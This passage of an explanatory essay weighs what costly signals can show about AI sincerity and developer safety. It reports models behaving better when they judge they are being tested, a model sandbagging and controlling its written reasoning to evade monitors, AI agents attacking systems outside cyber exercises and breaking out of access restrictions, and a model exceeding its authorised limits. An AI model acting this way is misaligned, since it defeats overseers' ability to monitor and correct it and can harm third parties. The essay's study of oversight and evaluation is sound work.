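| Leaks in 1% of conversations, whether or not they are tests | 0.40 | 0.00004 | almost 0 |
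| Keeps secrets in tests but leaks them elsewhere | 0.10 | 1 | 0.17 |

The tests almost rule out a system that leaks secrets at random. But they can't distinguish a system that always keeps secrets from one that keeps them only in tests. Another million runs wouldn't help, because both systems would pass those too. To tell them apart, the testers would have to make the tests indistinguishable from real use.

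Even perfect consistency in realistic tests would be evidence of reliability rather than sincerity, since a pocket calculator is also consistent without being sincere. Someone who only wants a secret kept could reasonably be satisfied with reliability. Sincerity becomes important in situations that nobody thought to test, because a system that really aims to keep the secret might find a way to do so, while a trained habit might not carry over.

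### Piety before an audience

A man who prays only when his neighbours can see him will pass any test that depends on them watching him. A similar problem arises when an AI model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Its good behaviour during the test is then weaker evidence of how it behaves when no one is watching.

Apollo found that in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's share was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about whether Astra was safe, given this awareness and the short time available for testing.

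One response is to build the test from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to AI systems, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce the next step. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, far less than in Apollo's scenarios but more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.8%. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. So noticing tests doesn't seem to explain Astra's better behaviour, unless it noticed some without writing about them.

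The replays were fairly realistic. When another model had to pick the real session from a pair, it wrongly picked Astra's replay 42.6% of the time. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would have been wrong about 50% of the time.

The comparison with piety is imperfect, because a man at prayer usually knows whether his neighbours are there, while a model has to infer from clues whether it is being observed and may be wrong. Awareness of a test can also make bad behaviour less informative. The UK government's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises, where it sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that everything might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly judges that the targets are fake, the result is weaker evidence that it would attack real ones. But the Institute points out that models from other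 developers have wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before taking actions they shouldn't have.

### Is written reasoning like an overheard remark?

The figures for evaluation awareness all come from reading what models write before they answer. Many current models first reason at length in ordinary language, producing a *chain of thought* that users may not see. If the model writes it for its own use, the chain of thought could be as revealing as the solar ambassador's overheard remark.

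Researchers test how much this reasoning leaves out by planting a hint in a question. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models, and averaged 53.9% for hints suggesting that the user favoured a particular answer. Young cites an earlier study by Chen and colleagues that found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

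These percentages depend partly on the method used to judge whether the reasoning acknowledges a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. But the reasoning clearly reveals more than the final answer alone. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and only 28.6% of the final answers.

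How strongly clean reasoning suggests sincerity depends on how often an insincere system's reasoning would reveal its motive. Suppose a sincere system, having no hidden motive, never appears to reveal one. If an insincere system's reasoning reveals its motive as often as the best model's revealed a hint, clean reasoning has a diagnostic ratio of 1/(1 − 0.899), or about 10. At the worst model's rate, the ratio is about 1.7, little better than that of eating a mushroom under threat. The true figures could be higher or lower, because a hint about a multiple-choice question is very different from a motive to deceive.

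Models' stated reasoning also leaves things out when researchers haven't planted anything. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models answered "yes" both when asked whether X was greater than Y and when asked whether Y was greater than X. At least one of the justifications they gave must have been unsound.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains that a question can influence a model's answer by two routes. It may shape the written reasoning, which then determines the answer, or it may determine the answer directly, without the reasoning having any effect. Researchers can tell these apart by altering the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes maths problems in which a model makes a mistake in its written steps and still gets the right answer, without writing any correction. The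 model must have worked out or remembered the answer some other way.

This suggests that written reasoning is most trustworthy when a model needs it to do the task. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down. But if it can't carry out a long and complicated deception without notes, its notes are close to being an index, because the deception depends on them. Young mentions an argument by Baker and colleagues that written reasoning can remain very useful for catching misbehaviour even if it doesn't fully explain how a model reached its answer.

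### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that someone watching it was less able to detect misbehavior. Astra's reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information, and the model was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. It could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing.

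OpenAI added that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told Astra to evade the monitors, and that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. It also found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the risk may be limited to misbehaviour that takes little reasoning.

But that limit may be loosening, which would leave people less to learn from reading a model's written reasoning. According to the system card, Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could, and tests by the AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can do this way may have grown about tenfold.

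OpenAI doesn't know why Astra became better at controlling its reasoning, though the ability grew during training by reward. The company is fairly confident that it didn't significantly reward the model for the content of its reasoning. Rewarding innocent-looking reasoning would turn it into another trained display. OpenAI is also quite confident that the model's new design did not cause the improvement. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra than about the precedent. They feared that other companies would take the design further, until people couldn't follow a model's reasoning at all. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper calling written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way of monitoring AI.

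### Reading the calculations themselves

A model could write misleading reasoning, but it still has to calculate its answer. *Interpretability* research tries to work out what the numbers inside a model represent. A common tool is a *probe*, a small program that learns to recognise a pattern in these numbers. To build a probe that detects falsehoods, researchers record these numbers as a model processes statements they know to be true or false, then train the probe to tell the two apart. They can then apply it to new statements.

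This comes closest to reading the man's thoughts about the mushroom, especially if the pattern also affects the model's answers, as the one Marks and Tegmark found did.

Probes can find information that a model's behaviour doesn't reveal. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models navigate simple grid worlds described in text, and used probes and direct questions to estimate what the models represented about their surroundings. The models often represented the relevant facts more reliably than their moves reflected. They had no one to deceive, though the same gap in a chatbot giving advice might look like lying. Okcu and colleagues note that their measurements don't by themselves identify the cause of each failure. A gap between what a model represents and what it does therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model is insincere.

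Interpretability tools also don't always help. *Would this change your answer?* tested explanations of what a small model, Qwen3-8B, had done, and found no improvement from these tools.

If a good lie detector flagged 95% of a model's lies and 1% of its honest statements, a statement it didn't flag would have a diagnostic ratio of 0.99/0.05, or about 20. Without giving up anything, the model would provide slightly better evidence of its sincerity than the man did by freely eating a mushroom, which had a ratio of 16.

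Accusations would be less reliable. If one statement in 1,000 is a lie, then 100,000 statements will include 100 lies, and the detector will flag 95 of them, along with 999 honest statements. Fewer than one in ten of the flagged statements would be lies, so someone would have to investigate each one before drawing any conclusion.

The 95% figure would also be hard to verify. To measure it, researchers need statements they know are lies, and the easiest way to get them is to instruct a model to lie. A model that lies on instruction may not be in the same internal state as one that misleads a user without being told to. If a developer rewards a model for passing the detector, training may also change the internal pattern without making the model more honest.

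Promises are even harder to check. A probe could find no sign of deceit when a chatbot promises to keep a secret, but if the chatbot has no aim that lasts until next month, the user can't learn from that result whether it will keep the promise.

### Who gets to look?

All of this evidence depends on access. Anyone with the skill and equipment can study a model with downloadable weights. For most leading commercial models, the developer decides who may examine the model, what they may see and for how long. Apollo tested Astra for three days and could see the model's reasoning for two of them. It compared Astra's awareness of tests with GPT-5.5's because it had no access to the reasoning of the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol.

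A developer with good tools could therefore have something like an index of its model's sincerity, but everyone else has only the developer's account of it. The developer gains if people trust its product, so a favourable account may be cheap talk. An unfavourable account, such as OpenAI's about monitorability, is easier to believe because a company has little reason to invent one.

Outside evaluators help to the extent that they can choose their own tests and publish what they find, and some developers have promised to give them access. But the public would still have to trust the evaluators and trust that the system people use is the one the evaluators examined. Downloadable weights solve only part of this problem, because a company that offers the model as a service could quietly run an altered version.

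By contrast, when a man eats a blue mushroom in the village square, his neighbours don't need his permission or special equipment to see what he is risking.

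## What do warranties, insurance and bonds from a developer show?

A customer who can't examine an AI system can still ask what its developer will pay if it fails. Because developers have money to lose, a promise to pay could be a credibility-enhancing display by the company, like eating a mushroom to show that it's safe. Economists have long studied such promises in the form of warranties on ordinary goods.

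Suppose two firms make similar machines. One firm's machines fail 1% of the time and the other's 5%. Buyers can't tell the machines apart, but would pay $30 more for one they thought was reliable. Each firm considers promising to pay the full $1,000 cost of any failure. The promise would cost the reliable firm $10 per machine on average and the unreliable firm $50. Only the reliable firm gains by making it, so the separating condition holds and buyers can trust the machine that comes with the promise.

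If the small print caps the payment at $200, the promise costs the reliable firm $2 and the unreliable one $10, so both make it and buyers learn nothing about either firm from it.

| Payment per failure | Average cost to the reliable firm | Average cost to the unreliable firm | Who gains by promising it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $2 | $10 | Both |
| $500 | $5 | $25 | Both |
| $1,000 | $10 | $50 | Only the reliable firm |
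| $4,000 | $40 | $200 | Neither |

In this example, the promise separates the firms only if the payment is between $600 and $3,000.

Buyers who don't claim have the same effect as a cap. Golding (1982), in *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality*, examines how the signal changes when some buyers never seek redress. If only half of the buyers with a broken machine claimed their $1,000, the promise would cost the unreliable firm $25, and the firm would gain by making it. This matters for AI because someone who never discovers that a chatbot's answer was wrong can't claim for it.

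### Why refusing a warranty can look bad

In 1977 Spence applied his theory of signalling to warranties. In his model of many competing firms, the better ones offer larger warranties. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, points out that buyers in this model must already know how warranties relate to quality. His own argument applies even to a single seller whom buyers have never dealt with.

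If a machine is worth $1,000 to a buyer when it works and nothing when it fails, a buyer who is promised a full refund for failure would pay up to $1,000 without knowing how reliable the machine is. At that price, a seller whose machines fail 1% of the time keeps an average of $990 per machine, and one whose machines fail 5% of the time keeps $950.

Suppose a seller instead asks for $985 with no refund. This would be a bargain if the machine were the reliable kind, which is worth $990 on average. But a seller of the reliable kind could have made $990 by offering the refund, so he would not ask for $985. Only a seller whose machines fail more than 1.5% of the time would make more money this way, and his machines are worth less than $985. The buyer should therefore refuse, and the same reasoning applies at any other price.

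In Grossman's model, every seller ends up offering a full warranty, so the warranty doesn't show which sellers have good products. Buyers don't need to know, because they are fully covered either way. But if a seller refused to offer one, buyers would infer that his product was bad.

Grossman's model assumes that sellers know the quality of their goods, and his main proof also assumes that buyers can't cause failures. The model also requires that both sides can observe a failure. Grossman gives the example of a lawyer who charges $10,000 if he wins a case and $1,000 if he loses. The client can't easily judge the lawyer's skill, but both will know whether he won.

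### Do real warranties track quality?

The evidence that better warranties indicate better products is mixed. Wiener (1985) found that appliances and vehicles with better warranties tended to be more reliable. But Gerner and Bryant (1981) found that warranties in five product categories were much alike despite differences in quality, and Garvin (1983) found that for some products, more coverage went with lower reliability.

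A less reliable product may carry a longer warranty, possibly because unknown firms have more to prove. *Warranty Signalling and Reputation* shows how this can happen in a model where a new firm competes with an established one whose reliability buyers know more about. Shops can also weaken the signal by promoting brands with shorter warranties. *Crossed signals*, a field study of appliances and electronics, suggests that independent retailers do this because they can then sell customers extra cover.

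Buyers seem to respond to warranties. *Consumers' perception of a warranty as a signal of quality* (Choi, 2006) describes how the carmaker Hyundai extended its American warranty on engines and transmissions from 5 years to 10 in 1999. Its market share rose from 1.1% to 4% in the following years. This doesn't prove that the warranty caused the rise, because Hyundai may also have been making better cars or selling them more cheaply.

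A generous warranty can expose a company to serious losses. In 2012, warranty costs put the truck maker Navistar at risk of bankruptcy. Navistar had presumably not expected its trucks to fail so often, so the warranty was better evidence of the company's confidence in its trucks than of their reliability.

### What do AI companies promise to pay for?

The largest AI companies make promises backed by money, mostly about copyright. A business that publishes text or pictures from an AI system could be sued by someone who claims the system copied their work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft each offer an *indemnity*, a promise to defend the customer against such a claim and usually to pay if the customer loses.

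The indemnities come with conditions. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) list each company's conditions. Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* reproduces Google's clause, and Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* explains what some of its customers must do to qualify.

| Company | What the indemnity covers | Some of the conditions |
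|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Intellectual property claims over paid use of its services or their output | The claim must not arise from changes the customer made, a patented invention in the output, or use of the output as a trademark |
| OpenAI | Intellectual property claims over output, for business customers | The customer must not have modified the output, or ignored or disabled relevant safety features |
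| Google | Intellectual property claims over unmodified output from listed services | The customer must not have bypassed filters or source citations |
| Microsoft | Certain intellectual property claims over output | Customers who can configure the safety settings must apply the required protections |

Anthropic and OpenAI exempt these indemnities from their usual limits on liability. It also makes sense for a developer to warrant what the indemnities cover, because the developer knows what data it used for training and the customer doesn't. Google Cloud covers claims about its training data as well as claims about output.

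But an indemnity is only modest evidence that a developer respects copyright. All four companies offer one, so it doesn't distinguish between them. A small competitor with carefully licensed data might be unable to afford one, in which case the indemnity would mostly show which companies are rich. Anthropic already offered its indemnity when it agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books. Those claims were against Anthropic rather than its customers, but they show that a developer with serious copyright problems may still choose to offer an indemnity.

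The same contracts promise very little about whether the AI's answers are true. Anthropic does not warrant that outputs are accurate, and it requires customers to warn users not to rely on factual claims without checking them. Both provisions were already in Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), while the indemnity has since become slightly broader. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI promised that its services would broadly match their documentation, but not that their output would be accurate. OpenAI's current service terms also make users responsible for what its AI agents do on their behalf, including purchases.

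A disclaimer has a diagnostic ratio fairly close to 1, because even the developer of an excellent system would have good reasons not to insure every answer. The same error rate could cost users nothing when they ask about films and cost an investor millions. Users also affect how often the system fails by choosing what to ask it. Grossman's reasoning, by which customers should suspect the worst of a seller who won't guarantee his product, is therefore too harsh here. But the disclaimer also means that the developer usually loses no money if a chatbot says it is certain and turns out to be wrong.

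### What is a promise of secrecy worth?

In its terms, Anthropic promises to keep confidential whatever a business customer sends to the AI and to share it only with people who need to know it. If Anthropic broke this promise, the terms would cap its liability at the fees the customer had paid over the previous 12 months, as far as the law allows. They also rule out compensation for lost business.

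Suppose a small firm pays Anthropic $3,000 a year and a leak costs the firm a client worth $200,000. The firm could recover at most $3,000 under the contract, and perhaps nothing, so the contract alone is little evidence that Anthropic will keep its word. Anthropic also has its reputation to protect, and damage to that would probably hurt it far more than paying the firm.

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has a similar cap, but makes an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. A company that never meant to keep a secret could therefore owe much more than one that leaked it through an ordinary mistake. A signal of sincerity needs roughly this difference, though the customer would have to prove what the company intended or how careless it was. Anthropic's terms have no such exception, but the law may impose one.

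It also matters whether a company can withdraw its promise. Anthropic can change its terms with 30 days' notice, though not for events that have already happened. OpenAI promised in the 2025 agreement not to materially weaken a customer's output indemnity without the customer's written consent. SAMexpert, a licensing consultancy, reports that Microsoft removed a paragraph from its terms in June that applied its copyright commitment to Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI agents, and that the summary of changes didn't mention the removal. According to another Microsoft page, the tool was still covered, but customers would have had to compare documents to find out.

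### When a court decides who pays

A company may have to pay for its chatbot's mistakes even if it never agreed to. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before a Canadian tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could apply for the reduced fare after buying his ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay.

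Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. Mr Li in Shijiazhuang lost money after a general chatbot got his cancellation fee wrong. He had less chance of holding his airline to the answer because the airline didn't run the chatbot.

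Air Canada had to stand behind its chatbot's claim about the airline's own fares, and the airline paid rather than the company that built the underlying technology. The ruling doesn't show that Air Canada was sincere, or even that it had thought about what its chatbot would say. But other companies now have a reason to check their chatbots more carefully.

The European Union has gone further for physical harm. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. Courts can presume that a product was defective if the maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence, and companies can't use contracts to escape this liability.

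The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses like Moffatt's. It also treats software, but not information, as a product. If a chatbot tells someone that a deadly mushroom is edible, courts will have to decide whether the fault is in the software or only in the information it provided.

### Why a duty on every seller doesn't distinguish them

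Suppose that a law makes both firms in the first example pay $1,000 for every failure. Both firms have the same duty to pay, so it doesn't show buyers which one is reliable. But the unreliable firm now pays an average of $50 per machine. Reducing its failure rate to 1% would save it $40 per machine, so it will fix the machines if this costs less than $40 each. Without the law or a warranty, it might save nothing by fixing them.

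In this respect the law works like a deposit that a marketplace requires from every AI agent. A reliable firm can no longer stand out by promising to pay what every firm must pay. Buyers might still learn something from prices if unreliable firms have to charge more to cover their losses.

Some economists doubt that the law should protect buyers in this way. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2015) describes an argument by Polinsky and Shavell that sellers already bear the expected cost of harm to their customers, because people pay less for dangerous products. On this view, liability is mainly needed to protect third parties. The argument is weak for AI if customers don't know how dangerous a system is, which is the problem a warranty is meant to solve. Goldberg and Zipursky add that customers and third parties are hard to separate, since a smoker's family also breathes his smoke.

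### What does it mean if an insurer accepts the risk?

An insurer can provide better evidence than a developer because it has money at stake and no product to promote. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering similar cover in 2025 with insurers at Lloyd's of London bearing the risk. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with certification against its own safety standard.

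Performance policies usually back a narrow claim. An insurer might test a chatbot, find that it answers 95% of questions correctly, and agree to pay if accuracy falls well below that level. The policy is then evidence that the insurer expects the chatbot to stay about that accurate. One wrong answer, such as the one Moffatt received, might not lead to a payout.

The premium is more informative than the existence of a policy. Suppose an insurer charges one developer $10,000 for a year of cover that pays $1 million if a system fails. To expect a profit, the insurer must think the chance of failure is below 1%. If it charges another developer $200,000 for the same cover, it may think the chance is nearly 20%. Both developers can truthfully advertise that they are insured, and the public rarely sees what they paid.

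Insurance can also weaken the developer's signal. If a developer promises to pay $1 million for a failure and then insures the full amount, it risks only its excess (the part of the loss it pays itself) and a higher premium next year. The insurer bears the rest of the loss, so it has to check the system carefully or make the developer keep part of the risk.

A certifier that earns a fee whether or not an AI system it approves later fails has some reason to be lenient. If it also has to pay for failures, leniency can cost it more than it earns, so its approval is better evidence.

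Many insurers would rather not cover AI risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional general liability clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion for some kinds of policy, which applies to almost any use of AI.

Insurers might add these exclusions because they worry about many losses happening at once, even if they don't think AI is dangerous. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses that each have a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims, or $10 million, and will rarely have to pay more than $13 million. But if all the businesses use the same AI model and would all be affected by a single flaw, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing that year and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. The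 average payout is the same in both cases, but a $1 billion payout could bankrupt the insurer.

### What if the developer can't afford the damage?

A promise to pay means little if the damage would exceed everything the company has. Shavell called this the *judgment-proof problem* in 1986. Someone who can't pay for all the harm he causes has too little reason to prevent it, because he loses the same amount whether the harm slightly exceeds his means or is a thousand times greater.

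Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion to its owners, and there is a 1% chance in the coming year that its system will cause an accident costing $2 trillion. A safety measure would halve the risk and cost $1 billion. It would prevent an average of $10 billion in harm, so it is worthwhile for society. But the owners can't lose more than their company, so the measure saves them an average of only 0.5% of $100 billion, or $500 million. If they care only about money, they won't pay for it.

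If a developer worth $100 billion promised to accept unlimited liability, the promise would be cheap talk beyond that amount, because the company couldn't pay more. Victims of a catastrophic accident would receive even less, since much of the company's value lies in its shares, which would collapse after the accident. If the accident killed enough people or brought down the government, there might be no court left to award damages.

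One solution is to make developers buy insurance. American nuclear operators must each have about $500 million of private cover, and they would share further costs after a serious accident, up to a total of about $16 billion. In the example, suppose the law required $150 billion of cover. The safety measure would reduce the insurer's expected payment by $750 million. If the insurer passed this on as a lower premium, the developer would save $750 million on top of its owners' $500 million, so the measure would be worth its $1 billion cost.

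But the insurer would have to know that the measure halves the risk. It has no record of past AI catastrophes to estimate from, and if it charges every developer the same premium, none will save money by being safer. It would also be hard to find $150 billion of cover when the whole American nuclear scheme provides about a tenth as much. Governments could insure the rest, but if they charged too little, they would be subsidizing developers' risk-taking.

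In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed instead that courts make developers pay extra for smaller accidents that might easily have become catastrophes. Suppose that for every accident costing $2 trillion there are 99 similar ones that cause little damage. A court could charge about $20 billion for each of the smaller accidents, which a company worth $100 billion could pay, and the total would roughly equal the harm from the catastrophe. But the ratio of 99 to 1 would be hard to prove, and a company could reasonably object to losing $20 billion over a guess.

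### Money that someone else can seize

A bond avoids the risk that a company will have spent the money by the time it is due. American law requires coal companies to post bonds before they start mining, to pay for restoring the land afterwards. Regulators let some large companies rely on their own finances instead, and several of these went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. Their guarantees were much less secure than a deposit that someone else holds, because they depended on the companies staying in business.

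A bond against an AI catastrophe would have to be enormous. The owners in the example would pay for the safety measure only if they stood to lose at least $200 billion, so they would have to deposit another $100 billion. If tying up that money cost them 5% a year, the bond would cost $5 billion annually even if nothing went wrong. A large company might manage this, but a new one with a safer system probably couldn't, so a bond would be better evidence of a developer's wealth than of its system's safety.

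It would also be hard to decide when to seize the money. If a criminal used three chatbots and a library book to make a weapon, a court would have to work out how much each had contributed.

A bond works better for a promise about the developer's own conduct. For example, a developer could promise to give outside evaluators 30 days with every new model before releasing it, and deposit $1 billion with a trustee for a year. It is much easier to establish whether the evaluators got their 30 days than whether a model caused a disaster, and the trustee could seize the money for a broken promise before anyone was harmed.

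Suppose being believed is worth $300 million to the developer and tying up the deposit costs $50 million. A developer that means to keep its promise gains $250 million by posting the bond. One that means to break it expects to lose money if the chance of being caught is more than 25%. But if releasing a model early would bring in an extra $5 billion, even certain loss of the deposit wouldn't deter the developer.

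## Have developers' costly acts matched their stated beliefs?

AI developers have also made promises about their own conduct without staking money on them, and some of these promises are now old enough to compare with what the companies did. The leading developers say that AI could cause a catastrophe and that they put safety first. Their conduct can support one of these claims without supporting the other, just as a smoker can sincerely believe that cigarettes may kill him and still smoke.

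### Four kinds of costly signal

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes four kinds of costly signal that companies and governments can send about AI. Patell and Guest (2026) explain in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the four differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether the sender's later conduct changes it.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | AI example |
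|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, only a sender who breaks the commitment pays | Publicly promising to test models before release |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building a large testing facility |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Holding back a finished product for months |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, some senders get part of it back | Investing in models that are easier to interpret |

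CSET's example of an instalment cost is Anthropic's decision to delay its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar. Anthropic gave up a head start that it could not later recover. Investing in interpretable models, by contrast, is a reducible cost, because a developer may recoup some of the money if it uses what it learns to fix faults early. A refundable bond is also a reducible cost, because a developer that keeps its promise gets the deposit back.

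Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rival states that it won't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that sunk costs are poor evidence of restraint, because an aggressive state gains more from being trusted than a restrained one does.

A costly act can fail to distinguish a careful developer from a careless one. Suppose that public trust is worth $2 billion to a careful developer and $3 billion to a careless one, including what it saves by skipping safety work. If winning that trust takes a $1 billion testing facility, both will build it. If the facility costs $2.5 billion, only the careless one will. Now suppose people instead ask for a promise that costs nothing to keep and $4 billion to break. The careful developer can make it for free, but the careless one would expect to lose $1 billion overall if it thought people would catch it breaking the promise.

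Tied hands therefore look like the best kind of signal, but Patell and Guest identify two weaknesses. The penalty for breaking a promise may seem large today but be trivial to someone who has gained enormous power from AI. The people who made the promise may also change their minds or be replaced by people who never intended to keep it.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Developers need computing power to train and run their products, so keeping this promise would have been a sacrifice.

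Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never provided the 20% and repeatedly refused the team's requests. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1% to 2%. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned in May 2024. A later Fortune article (2024) quotes his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

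OpenAI worded the promise so loosely that it is hard to measure how badly the company broke it. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power a year in July 2023 and 250 the following spring. A fifth of everything would then be 50 units a year for the team by the spring, while a fifth of the 2023 capacity would be only 20. Because OpenAI hoped to solve the problem in four years, it could even have meant a fifth of one year's supply spread over all four, which is 5 units a year. That would be 2% of the total by the spring, close to what the New Yorker reportedly found. Few readers of the announcement would have expected so little, and Fortune's sources clearly didn't.

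A company that cared little about safety could have made this promise to attract researchers and reassure the public, since nobody could enforce it. Breaking the promise is stronger evidence than making it. Suppose a developer that put safety first would keep such a promise with probability 0.7, even when its products were short of computing power, and one that didn't would keep it with probability 0.2. Breaking it then has a diagnostic ratio of 0.3/0.8, or about 0.4, which would lower the probability that the company put safety first from 50% to about 27%. These probabilities are guesses, as are those for the other cases below. The broken promise is much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI's leaders thought AI was dangerous, because people often neglect dangers they believe in.

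### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need as its models became more capable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models.

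Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons:

1. **The thresholds were unclear.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
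2. **Governments weren't acting.** Anthropic had hoped that its warnings would lead to rules for everyone, but politicians had become more interested in competitiveness and growth.
3. **No company could meet the highest standards alone.** Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

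Anthropic still promises to delay its models in two situations. One is when it has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at the frontier can make a strong case that its models are safe, and Anthropic can't yet match them. It has made no promise to delay if several companies have similarly capable models and some of those companies are careless. Anthropic also decides for itself whether either situation has arisen.

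Promises with such narrow conditions are cheap for an insincere company to make. Suppose a delay would cost $20 billion and being trusted is worth $3 billion. A careless developer that saw a 50% chance of having to delay would expect keeping the promise to cost $10 billion, which is more than the trust is worth. If the conditions reduced that chance to 5%, the expected cost would fall to $1 billion, and the developer would gain by making the promise.

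The blogger Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider every AI company's safety commitments worthless. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

The company kept part of the original policy. It developed filters to stop people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, and put the required safeguards in place in May 2025. But by its own account, it could do this at a reasonable cost. It withdrew the part that might have been extremely expensive, and did so before it applied.

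Anthropic would have withdrawn its promise to pause whether it had sincerely come to believe that pausing alone was useless or had never meant to pause. The withdrawal might be about 0.7 times as likely from a sincere company as from an insincere one, so it is only mild evidence of insincerity. Anthropic also explained the change openly, whereas OpenAI simply failed to deliver the computing power it had promised. The withdrawal matters more for judging how much people should have relied on the promise in the first place. A public promise constrains a company only if withdrawing it is difficult or damaging, and Anthropic's board could approve a new policy whenever it wanted.

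### Stopping after something has gone wrong

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its training by reward for two weeks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. In September an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI paused other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

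Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. It then halted its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

These pauses delayed the companies in a fast race, and shelving a finished model also means giving up sales. But a company that cared only about money might do the same, just as a carmaker would stop selling a car whose brakes fail. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The lawsuit came after the pauses, but OpenAI's lawyers could have anticipated it.

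If a developer that feared a catastrophe would pause after such an attack with probability 0.9, and one that feared only lawsuits and lost customers would do so with probability 0.6, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. The shelved release is perhaps slightly better evidence, because OpenAI found the fault in its own tests before any customer had used the model. But OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it lifted the hold on its largest training run. A pause would be much better evidence if a company began it before any accident and continued it while its rivals went ahead.

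### Letting outsiders in

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down and promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise that day. The promises were equally easy to make, so people could learn little from them until the companies acted.

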